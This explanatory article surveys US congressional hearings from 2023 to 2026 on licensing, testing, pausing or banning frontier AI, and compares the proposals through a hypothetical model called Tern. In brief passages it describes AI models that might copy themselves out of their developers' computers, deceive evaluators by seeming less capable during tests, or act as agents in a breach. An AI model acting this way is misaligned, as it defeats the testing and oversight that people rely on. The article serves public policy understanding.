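# US congressional hearings on pausing, licensing or limiting frontier AI development

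## What a congressional hearing can do, and which limits on AI were discussed

Since the spring of 2023, US Senate and House committees have asked company leaders, researchers and former employees whether the federal government should restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that develop them. Some witnesses wanted little more than published safety reports, some wanted a license for every large developer, and a few wanted development to stop. Others told Congress to leave developers mostly alone. Nearly all of this testimony addresses two disputed questions: whether limits on American companies would give China the lead, and whether those companies can regulate themselves.

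A hearing is a formal public session at which a committee takes testimony for the record. It does not make law, and the committee is not required to write legislation afterward.

### How a hearing works

Every committee has a chair from the majority party, who picks the bills and subjects that get attention, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a primer by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into four kinds: legislative, oversight (of the executive branch), investigative and confirmation. A legislative hearing doesn't require a bill. Senators often hold one to work out what a bill should contain, as they did in the first Senate Judiciary hearing on AI, in May 2023. A bill can also advance without a hearing.

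Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that they may also invite only people who hold a particular view. In most Senate committees, minority members can demand a day of hearings with witnesses they choose, but they seldom invoke that rule formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. Agreement among witnesses may only reflect whom the chair wanted to hear, so counting witnesses for and against licensing is a poor way to find out what experts think.

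Most people invited to testify accept, partly for the publicity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepted in 2023 but declined in September 2026, according to the subcommittee chairman cited in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. Some committees leave that decision to the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), and others require a majority vote.

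The minority party can therefore ask for testimony or answers, but it can rarely compel them on its own. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make them do so. The Democrats could still send OpenAI their questions by letter.

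Senate witnesses normally file a written statement at least a day ahead and then summarize it aloud. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, for example, the former OpenAI forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) posted a five-minute talk with a link to a much fuller written version. Members then ask questions. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains, and several Senate committees set their own time limits. These limits keep the exchanges that reach the news short, and the actual argument is more often in the written statement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) has all three statements from the committee's second AI hearing available to download.

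*Senate Committee Hearings* (Heitshusen, 2017) reports that most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings. The Judiciary Committee does so by custom. An unsworn witness who lies can still be criminally liable, because the law against false statements covers congressional inquiries.

After the hearing, senators can send written questions, and the answers go into the published record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the May 2023 hearing, includes further questions to Altman from four senators, one of whom, Thom Tillis, is not listed as present that day. Ten outside submissions follow the answers, including letters from the AI company Stability AI and from a member of the union at Google's parent company. A report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, fills more than 1,200 pages. The printed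 record came out the year after the hearing, although Senate rules require a transcript or recording online within 21 business days.

### Meetings that resemble hearings

Unlike a hearing, which centers on witnesses, a markup is a meeting where a committee works on a bill's text. Members offer amendments, vote on them, and then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Subcommittees can hold both hearings and markups, but only a full committee can report a bill to the chamber.

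Other meetings leave less of a public record than hearings do. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard from executives, researchers and labor leaders, with no sworn testimony or official transcript. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) described plans for a smaller meeting on September 16, 2026, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Senators of both parties could attend, but the public could not check afterward what they were told.

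A member can also hold a public panel without a committee, inviting guests who are free to decline. Such a panel may be as informative as a hearing, but it has no subpoena power or official record, and opponents have no guaranteed chance to ask questions. News reports do not always distinguish these panels from hearings. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna as leading "a House hearing" in September 2026. Khanna is a Democrat, and Republicans chaired every House committee at the time, so this may have been an event that the minority organized.

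### Who held the gavel

Control of Congress was split in 2023–24. Republicans held the House by 219 seats to 212 in February 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024). Democrats controlled the Senate with 48 Democrats and three independents against 49 Republicans. In 2025–26 Republicans held both chambers. *Membership of the 119th Congress* lists the same 219 to 212 split in the House as of August 2025, and a Senate of 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents allied with the Democrats.

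Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee that held the 2023 hearings on AI, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as ranking member. By September 2026, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee, with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, as ranking member.

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. They won at least 258 House seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to AP's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They were on track for at least 54 Senate seats, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), written two days after the vote, before counting had finished. Once in control, Democrats will chair every committee and control most subpoenas. The law firm expects the first subpoenas early in the year, after committees have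 organized and adopted their rules. Until then, the incoming chairs can send letters.

Congress can hold a hearing more easily than it can pass a law. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. The Democrats will not have enough votes on their own to do either, and President Trump's message on election night was the single word "VETO". Morrison Foerster thinks comprehensive legislation is unlikely and expects Congress to turn to hearings and other oversight instead.

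### The kinds of limit

To compare the proposals, suppose a company plans to train a model called Tern for five months in a large data center, use it internally for a while, and then sell access to the public. The limits below are listed roughly from mildest to strictest.

A transparency rule would let the company release Tern whenever it chose, but would require it to publish how it tests Tern, which risks it knows about, and perhaps any serious accidents. Blumenthal asked for similar disclosures, and for access for independent researchers, when he opened the May 2023 hearing.

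Evaluation means structured testing for dangerous abilities or behavior. Testers might check whether Tern can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it tries to avoid being shut down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals on an important question, who runs the tests. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organizations. Under a testing rule, the company could still release Tern after an alarming result unless another rule attached a consequence to that result.

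Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm after it happens. The company would not need permission to train or sell Tern, but if Tern, working as an agent for a customer, broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue. The threat of having to pay is meant to make the company careful beforehand. Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023) records a somewhat stronger proposal that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made in July 2023. The government would remove from the market any system that crossed certain lines, so Tern could go on sale but might later be withdrawn.

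Licensing and pre-release approval both require a company to get government permission before it acts. Under a licensing rule, the company needs a license before it trains or releases a model like Tern, and the government can take the license away. Pre-release approval applies to the model itself. The company may train Tern without asking, but it may not release it until a government body has cleared it. People often use "licensing" for both. Hashim and colleagues, for instance, call the MONITOR Act a licensing regime but describe approval before release.

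A check before public release comes at the right moment if the main worry is what customers will do with Tern. But it might come too late if the worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system, because that danger could begin while Tern is still running inside the company. This seems to be why the SAFE draft also covers internal use.

Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities or of the inputs to AI development. Tern could go ahead, but perhaps with no more than twice the computing power of the company's previous model, or only if human researchers, rather than Tern, direct the design of the next model. The SAFE draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill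 to address pacing directly.

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to training or developing systems above a stated level. If Tern is above that level, its five months of training do not start, or they stop partway. The best-known request came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Any pause has to specify what ends it, and ending it on a fixed date is very different from ending it "once we know it is safe".

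In September 2026, Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026, the White House has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, which makes some headlines confusing. Tern's developer might object less to this ban than to a licensing rule. If Tern falls short of superintelligence, the ban would not affect it, while a licensing rule would bring immediate paperwork and delay.

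The ordering is only rough, because a proposal's place in it depends on its thresholds and conditions. An approval rule that demands proof nobody can supply, for example, works as a ban until somebody can supply it. Unlike voluntary commitments, all seven are limits that Congress could make binding, meaning that the government could enforce them. The White House had just obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies when Blumenthal complained, at the July 2023 hearing, that many were unspecific and that nobody could enforce them.

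### The hearings

These are the main hearings at which such limits came up.

| Date | Committee | Title | Main witnesses | Limit at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr. 19, 2023 | Senate Armed Services, Cybersecurity Subcommittee | State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications to Improve Department of Defense Operations | Jason Matheny (RAND), Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Josh Lospinoso (Shift5) | Pause |
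| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, Privacy, Technology, and the Law Subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Licensing |
| July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, same subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Evaluation, removal from the market, liability |
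| Sept. 12, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, same subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | Licensing |
| Sept. 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary, same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner and William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) | Transparency, evaluation |
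| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | Pre-release approval |
| June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments) | Transparency, evaluation |
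| Sept. 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census Subcommittee | Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks | Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Paul Ohm (Georgetown) | Liability, pacing |

Congress returned to AI after the midterms, but mostly to topics other than limits on its development. On December 1, a House subcommittee discussed AI's benefits in the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Two days later, senators questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips diverted to China. Another House subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on frontier AI and encryption for December 10. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses for that hearing, none from a frontier AI company.

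Six of the eight hearings in the table took place in subcommittees, which cannot send a bill to the floor. The House select committee has no power to legislate. Only the Commerce Committee, which held the May 2025 hearing, could have reported a bill to its chamber by itself.

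## The case for licensing the most capable AI systems

Licensing received its strongest support at the first of the Senate Judiciary hearings on AI, on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of the three witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Gary Marcus, wanted the government to license powerful AI models. Altman's company would have been among the first to need a license. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had long criticized the kind of system OpenAI sold. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

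Blumenthal opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice and ChatGPT had written the words, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He then asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. Much of the morning went to fairly familiar risks like this, including election lies, lost jobs and imitation Garth Brooks songs, so it is a little odd that Altman meant the boldest proposal of the day for models nobody had built yet.

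### Altman's agency

Altman's opening statement only suggested that the government might combine licenses and tests for models above some level of capability. He gave details later, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English.

Altman said he would start by creating an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licenses when needed. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had earlier asked whether the threat of losing their business would make companies behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should have the power to take it away.

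Altman also proposed safety standards for the agency to enforce. A model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before its developer could deploy it. One test would check whether the model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Experts independent of both the developer and the agency would then audit the model against the standards, perhaps by checking its scores on particular questions.

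Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer these rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to send the senator recommendations for people who would be qualified.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would need to define which models the agency would cover, and asked Altman to try defining them. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing that goes into a model, though the number would have to change over time and might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman named the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

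The first example fits badly with what Altman had told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat. Hirono had remarked that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without any licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said the license was for later systems, as companies approach artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), not for what models could do in 2023. But Marcus had already told the subcommittee about a preprint that found that opinionated language models change their users' views. If influencing beliefs is enough to require a license, the models of 2023 might have needed one.

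In written answers after the hearing, Altman (2023) left open how to define the covered models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms, and said he looked forward to working on both with policymakers. He referred senators to the GPT-4 System Card, in which OpenAI described its own testing, for a list of dangerous-capability tests. This may well have been the best material available, but it came from a company that would have to pass the tests.

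### Marcus's safety review

Marcus wanted AI systems to be reviewed before wide release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear a new drug before it goes on sale. He told Kennedy that if a company plans to introduce a product to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The developer would make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would judge whether it had dealt with enough of the risks.

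Marcus also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that would continue the review after release and have the authority to recall products. His example was Sydney, Microsoft's new chatbot, which in February 2023 had advised a *New York Times* reporter to get a divorce. Earlier chatbots had come off the market after similar trouble, and Marcus said he would have withdrawn Sydney for a time too. Microsoft kept it running, which Marcus called a wake-up call. He said it led him to turn from writing mostly about technical questions to policy.

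Marcus thought existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could each help regulate AI, but that the number of risks and the expertise required called for a new Cabinet-level organization. He also wanted public money for research into more trustworthy systems, and an international AI safety body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He thought companies might welcome global coordination, because without it they could end up training a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries. Altman supported an international approach and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could get other countries to cooperate because of its power over the companies and the limited supply of advanced chips.

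Altman and Marcus often agreed, but Altman's license would depend on how powerful a model is, while Marcus's would depend mostly on how many people will use it. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users would need Marcus's review but might never need Altman's license. A very capable model that a company kept for its own engineers would need Altman's license but might never need Marcus's review. Altman's version therefore seems better suited to catastrophic risks, and Marcus's to the bad medical advice and made-up accusations he had described that morning.

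Both versions argue that someone other than the developer should check these systems in advance, because nobody can yet guarantee that they are safe and some of the harm could be widespread before anyone has time to react. Marcus added that the developers' promises are weak evidence, because "missions drift" when this much money is at stake. The argument doesn't depend on AI already being very dangerous, but it does assume that a regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and most of the problems with licensing stem from that assumption.

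### What the senators made of it

Richard Durbin of Illinois, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

Regret over social media explains much of the enthusiasm. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Durbin said the government had decided to protect a young industry while it grew, and that he wasn't happy with the result. Altman said he wasn't either. Graham described a mother who calls a social media company three times about the bullying of her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act on social media when it had the chance, and now had the same choice with AI.

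The journalist Timothy B. Lee questioned that lesson a few days later in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He doubted that Congress could have foreseen the harms of social media 10 or 20 years earlier, and noted that there was still no consensus on how to fix them. A defender of licensing might make the narrower argument that Congress did not need to predict every harm to avoid giving platforms such broad legal protection. That argument supports leaving AI companies open to lawsuits, but it less clearly supports requiring a license.

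Of the senators, Graham pushed hardest for a federal AI licensing agency. He said you can't just build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and governs how companies build them. He called a license "the simplest way" and wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he thought should be easy to create. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress cannot keep up with technology. He compared the moment to when Congress created commissions for the railroads and Wall Street, and said he would reintroduce a bill for a digital commission. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, instead compared AI to the car, a wonderful invention that several federal agencies now regulate. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

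These comparisons are decent evidence that dangerous technologies often get their own regulator, but they are less useful for judging whether an AI regulator would know what to look for. Engineers can describe in advance what a failing reactor looks like. But Marcus told Hirono that nobody knows how to build an AI system that understands harm in its full breadth, and he had said earlier that even the makers do not entirely understand how their systems work.

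Some members were more doubtful. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. He called Marcus's safety review a good suggestion but wasn't sure he agreed with it. Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme big enough for the technology. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that even if Congress created ten agencies, the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

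By the end of the hearing, Hawley had proposed an alternative to licensing. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, including through class actions. Altman thought people could sue already, but agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits, but thought they would be too slow, and in some ways slower than Congress, because a case can take a decade or more and existing law has gaps. For instance, a foreign government might produce billions of pieces of misinformation, and it isn't obvious who would sue over them or under what law.

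Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful by itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. His office's press release from the same day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), had company liability in its headline. Hawley's answer is fair when the victims can identify the company and the company can pay. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than any company owns, because the company could not pay for all the damage. The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for such disasters.

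### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Congress showed "no immediate sign" of writing sweeping AI rules, according to an AP report that Fortune (2023) carried on the day of the hearing. Blumenthal and Hawley nevertheless had a framework for a US AI Act by September 7, the date on Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). It combined the license that Graham and Altman had discussed with the lawsuits that Hawley wanted.

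Licensing is the first of five parts in the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would also track AI's economic effects, including effects on employment. Its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

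The second part, on liability, would let both the oversight body and private individuals take action against a company whose system violates privacy or civil rights or causes other legally recognized harm. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not cover AI. The third part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth would require developers to disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety, give independent researchers access, and mark AI-generated deepfakes. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the oversight body would publish a database of serious incidents. The last part would give consumers a right to human review of certain decisions and control over their personal data, and would strictly limit generative AI involving children.

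The senators' licensing proposal is broader and vaguer than Altman's. It names GPT-4, which was already on the market, whereas Altman had wanted to license later systems. It also names facial recognition, so it covers particular uses as well as powerful models. It requires companies to have a testing program but doesn't specify any dangerous abilities to test for or a score that a model must reach. Although the heading refers to a licensing regime, the text under it mostly describes registration and doesn't state when the oversight body could refuse or revoke a license.

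### Microsoft's support and Hartzog's warning

Five days later the subcommittee heard from Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president; Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University; and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally was warier than the other two of limits on building models. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year, and that he could trace the framework's proposals to specific comments from Altman and other witnesses. A lightly edited text of the full session appears in Miller (2023), in *Transcript*.

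Smith largely supported the framework. He called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high risk scenarios", though not sufficient for every problem. He did not want one agency to do everything. He said the FDA, for example, should keep approving new drugs while learning to assess the AI involved. He suggested rules for the most powerful models, the applications that use them for high-risk decisions, and the data centers that run them. He also said an AI system that controls something like the electrical grid should have a safety brake, which he likened to the circuit breaker in a house.

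Ossoff asked what exactly the government would license. Smith compared the process to aircraft certification, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing plane as safe before United Airlines can fly it. Similarly, the developer of some future "GPT 12" would need a license after certification and before release. To keep the process from slowing everything down, Smith wanted common industry standards for training, national regulation on top of them, and some international coordination, as in civil aviation since the 1940s.

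Smith had also compared the license to a driver's license, which implies different rules from his airplane comparison. A driver's license lets a person drive any ordinary car, while the FAA certifies each aircraft design, so Boeing has to apply again for the next one. Smith's airplane comparison, like Marcus's drug review, implies approval before release. The framework's conditions mostly concern how a company runs itself, and a company with an excellent safety program could still produce a dangerous model.

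Aviation is also an imperfect model for licensing, because regulators can certify an unsafe plane. Blumenthal cited the Boeing 737 MAX to show that airlines around the world look to the United States to approve a redesign. But the plane needed a redesign because of crashes that happened after the FAA had certified it.

Hawley wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot above 13. Smith defended its use as a math tutor and would not commit to a higher age. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children, Smith said he wasn't asking for trust. "That's why you have a licensing obligation," he said, though Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

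Hartzog worried that Congress would pass rules that look strong but change little. His "half measures" included transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles, as well as audits, assessments and certifications. He argued that companies can turn such procedures into box-checking and keep the business model that caused the harm. He later defined a half measure as something "necessary but not sufficient" that gives people the illusion of having done enough while leaving financial incentives unchanged.

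He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems and to impose non-negotiable duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. He also wanted outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. He said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist.

Hartzog praised the framework for using many tools at once, but his criticism applies directly to its license, because risk management, testing programs and incident reports are all procedures. Whether they amount to a half measure depends on whether the oversight body can refuse a license because the test results were bad, which the framework leaves unclear. That power would give a company a strong reason to build a different model, but if the body can only check that the company ran some tests, the company can pass by doing the paperwork.

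Smith and Blumenthal agreed that half measures would not be enough. Hirono said she wasn't sure what "half measures" meant for a technology that anyone can use for anything. Kennedy thought the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a carefully designed bill and expected it to take small steps.

### One developer goes through the scheme

Much remained to be decided, including whether the developer of Tern, the imaginary model introduced earlier, would need a license. The framework covers "sophisticated" general-purpose models and gives GPT-4 as an example, so a model much stronger than GPT-4 presumably counts, but a slightly weaker one might not. Under the capability threshold that Altman preferred, the developer could not be sure until it had finished training Tern, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before then. A computing threshold would give an answer at the start, but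 it would become outdated as training methods improved. If the threshold were 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and a new method halved the computing needed for a given ability, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could match one at the threshold without needing a license.

Supporters of licensing also wanted clearer criteria for who would need a license. In CNAS (2023), a security think tank's collection of comments from the day after the May hearing, Josh Wallin found Altman's proposals consistent with other expert views but asked which metrics would decide whether a company needs a license to train. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also wanted the key terms defined. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that a new body might be needed to license AI software. The Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*,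 asked for specific criteria in the bill's text, with thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as it learned more. Blumenthal and Hawley included a threshold of 10^26 operations in a later bill, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The framework doesn't settle whether a company would need permission to begin training. Altman's opening statement mentioned licenses for both development and release. Smith told Ossoff that it should mostly be a license to deploy. In his version, the company might have to tell an independent authority when a training run starts and ends, but it would not have to wait for a response.

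Smith's license could come too late to prevent the danger Altman gave as an example, since a model might copy itself out of its developer's computers during internal use. A license to train would come early enough, but the regulator would have to decide before there was a model to test. Licensing in two stages might work better, with a limited permit to train and a fuller review before the company starts using the model, though nobody at the hearings spelled out such a scheme.

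Someone now has to test Tern. Under the framework, the company runs a testing program, the oversight body may audit the company, and outside researchers get access to data. Altman wanted independent auditors, and Marcus wanted scientifically qualified outsiders to review the safety case. None of these proposals specified who would choose the auditors and outside experts, who would pay them, or what would happen if they disagreed with the company.

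The tests also have problems. Marcus explained that if a model's training data contains the test questions, a good score may show only that the model memorized them, so testers need to know what data it was trained on. Lee pointed out that people who fear superintelligent AI generally expect it to be good at deception, and such a system could appear less capable and more harmless during a test than it really is. Lee also reported in Understanding AI that Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, thought the First Amendment would make it hard to limit AI-generated misinformation. A law requiring a license to generate political speech would probably fail in court. If so, the regulator could test Tern for help with biological weapons, but perhaps not for some of the election lies that had worried many senators.

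If Tern passed the biology test but failed the one on copying itself, Altman's plan would bar the company from releasing it. Marcus's plan would require the company to persuade reviewers that the benefits outweigh this risk. The framework requires tests but sets no consequence for failing them, so it is unclear whether the company could release Tern.

Passing a review before release wouldn't end the problem either, since outsiders can add to a model afterward. Marcus told Hirono that Auto-GPT frightened him. Other developers built this program shortly after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, and it gave the system access to the internet and to source code. A reviewer who had tested only the original chatbot would have missed what the system could do with that access.

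Finally, the company might publish Tern's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Even if the government withdrew the company's license the next day, people would still have their copies. Smith imagined an academic at Hartzog's university who builds a small open model that does only four things well, one of which is helping to create a virus that spreads around the world. That model might fall below any computing threshold. He called "Who needs a license?" one of the hard questions, because a rule strict enough to catch this academic would also catch many people who pose no danger.

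Ossoff asked how the government could know what people were loading onto a device that might not even be online. Hartzog answered that there are limits to what anyone will know, and that trying to track everything would require surveillance on a scale never seen before. Smith's partial solution was to build safety controls into data centers, so that open models could run there under supervision. This could work for people who rent computing from a company like Microsoft, but it would not affect a copy on a private machine. Licensing therefore looks much more workable for models that a few companies keep on their own servers than for open-weight models in general.

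### Would a license protect the companies that hold it?

A license that only big companies can get protects them from smaller competitors. When Welch asked in May what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. He said the government would appear to be acting while "we just keep out the little players" who cannot bear the burden. Lee also thought licensing could cement the dominance of companies like Google and OpenAI. He suggested that Congress wait a year or two, pay for research into AI's harms, and create an agency to investigate cybersecurity weaknesses in real systems.

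Altman responded by proposing to exempt small developers. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the rules should leave room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He conceded that a smaller model can still cause great harm, so the exemption carries a safety risk.

A licensing threshold also only helps companies that stay small. A startup that wants to compete with OpenAI's best model has to cross it eventually, and then needs the same license but has fewer lawyers to help get it. How much this matters depends on how long a license takes to get and how much it costs compared with training. Altman said that few companies would be able to train frontier models anyway because of the resources required. If a license added a few percent to the cost of training, it would hardly change who competes. A year's delay,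 however, could easily ruin a newcomer, while an older company would still have income from its existing products. The objection is plausible, but nobody estimated the cost or the delay in the questioning at either hearing, so it is hard to tell how serious it is.

Booker worried that a few companies would dominate AI whether or not Congress licensed it. Altman saw dangers in that but also benefits, since a small number of leading developers is easier to watch. He also argued that OpenAI spreads power by letting thousands of other businesses build on its models. Booker had heard such promises about earlier technologies and wasn't convinced. Marcus feared a mix of technocracy and oligarchy in which a few companies shape what people believe, using data that outsiders can't inspect. Licensing would make those companies accountable without reducing their power.

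Hawley objected to the agency itself. He said that agencies usually get captured by "the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the country's history for 100 years. Altman's offer to recommend people to run the new agency was harmless enough, but it shows how capture can start, because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work, or used to work, for the companies that build them.

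The framework partly addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators wrote to limit capture and the "revolving door" between agency and industry. Such rules can stop an official from owning shares in a company or leaving to join it, but they don't give the agency the expertise Blumenthal had said it would need. If they are too strict, they may deter people who have that expertise.

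A better protection may be that the oversight body would not enforce the law alone. Injured people could sue, and the framework suggests letting state attorneys general enforce the law too. If the oversight body was too lenient with a company, a court or a state could still act. Hawley expected an agency to fail and had proposed lawsuits as a replacement, but they seem to work better as a backup. Lawsuits would come after the harm, so they could not replace an honest decision about whether to release a model.

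Smith also accepted that a license must not be so hard to get that only a few big companies can have one, although he left open how to prevent this. Microsoft had its own interest in the rules, since it sold the kind of secure data center that he wanted them to favor.

An argument for licensing can be right even if the witness making it would benefit. Also, if OpenAI had mainly wanted licensing to keep competitors out, one would expect Altman to have kept asking for it. But by May 2025 he was telling senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

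## The case for requiring proof of safety before superintelligence is built

The May 2023 hearing was mostly about chatbots and what people might do with them. On July 25 the same subcommittee held another hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", much of it about machines that might act on their own. Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary", and that the image of an out-of-control AI copying itself held their attention, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He later asked the witnesses about "superhuman AI", which means much the same as superintelligence.

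The witnesses were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on deep learning. All three had recently signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

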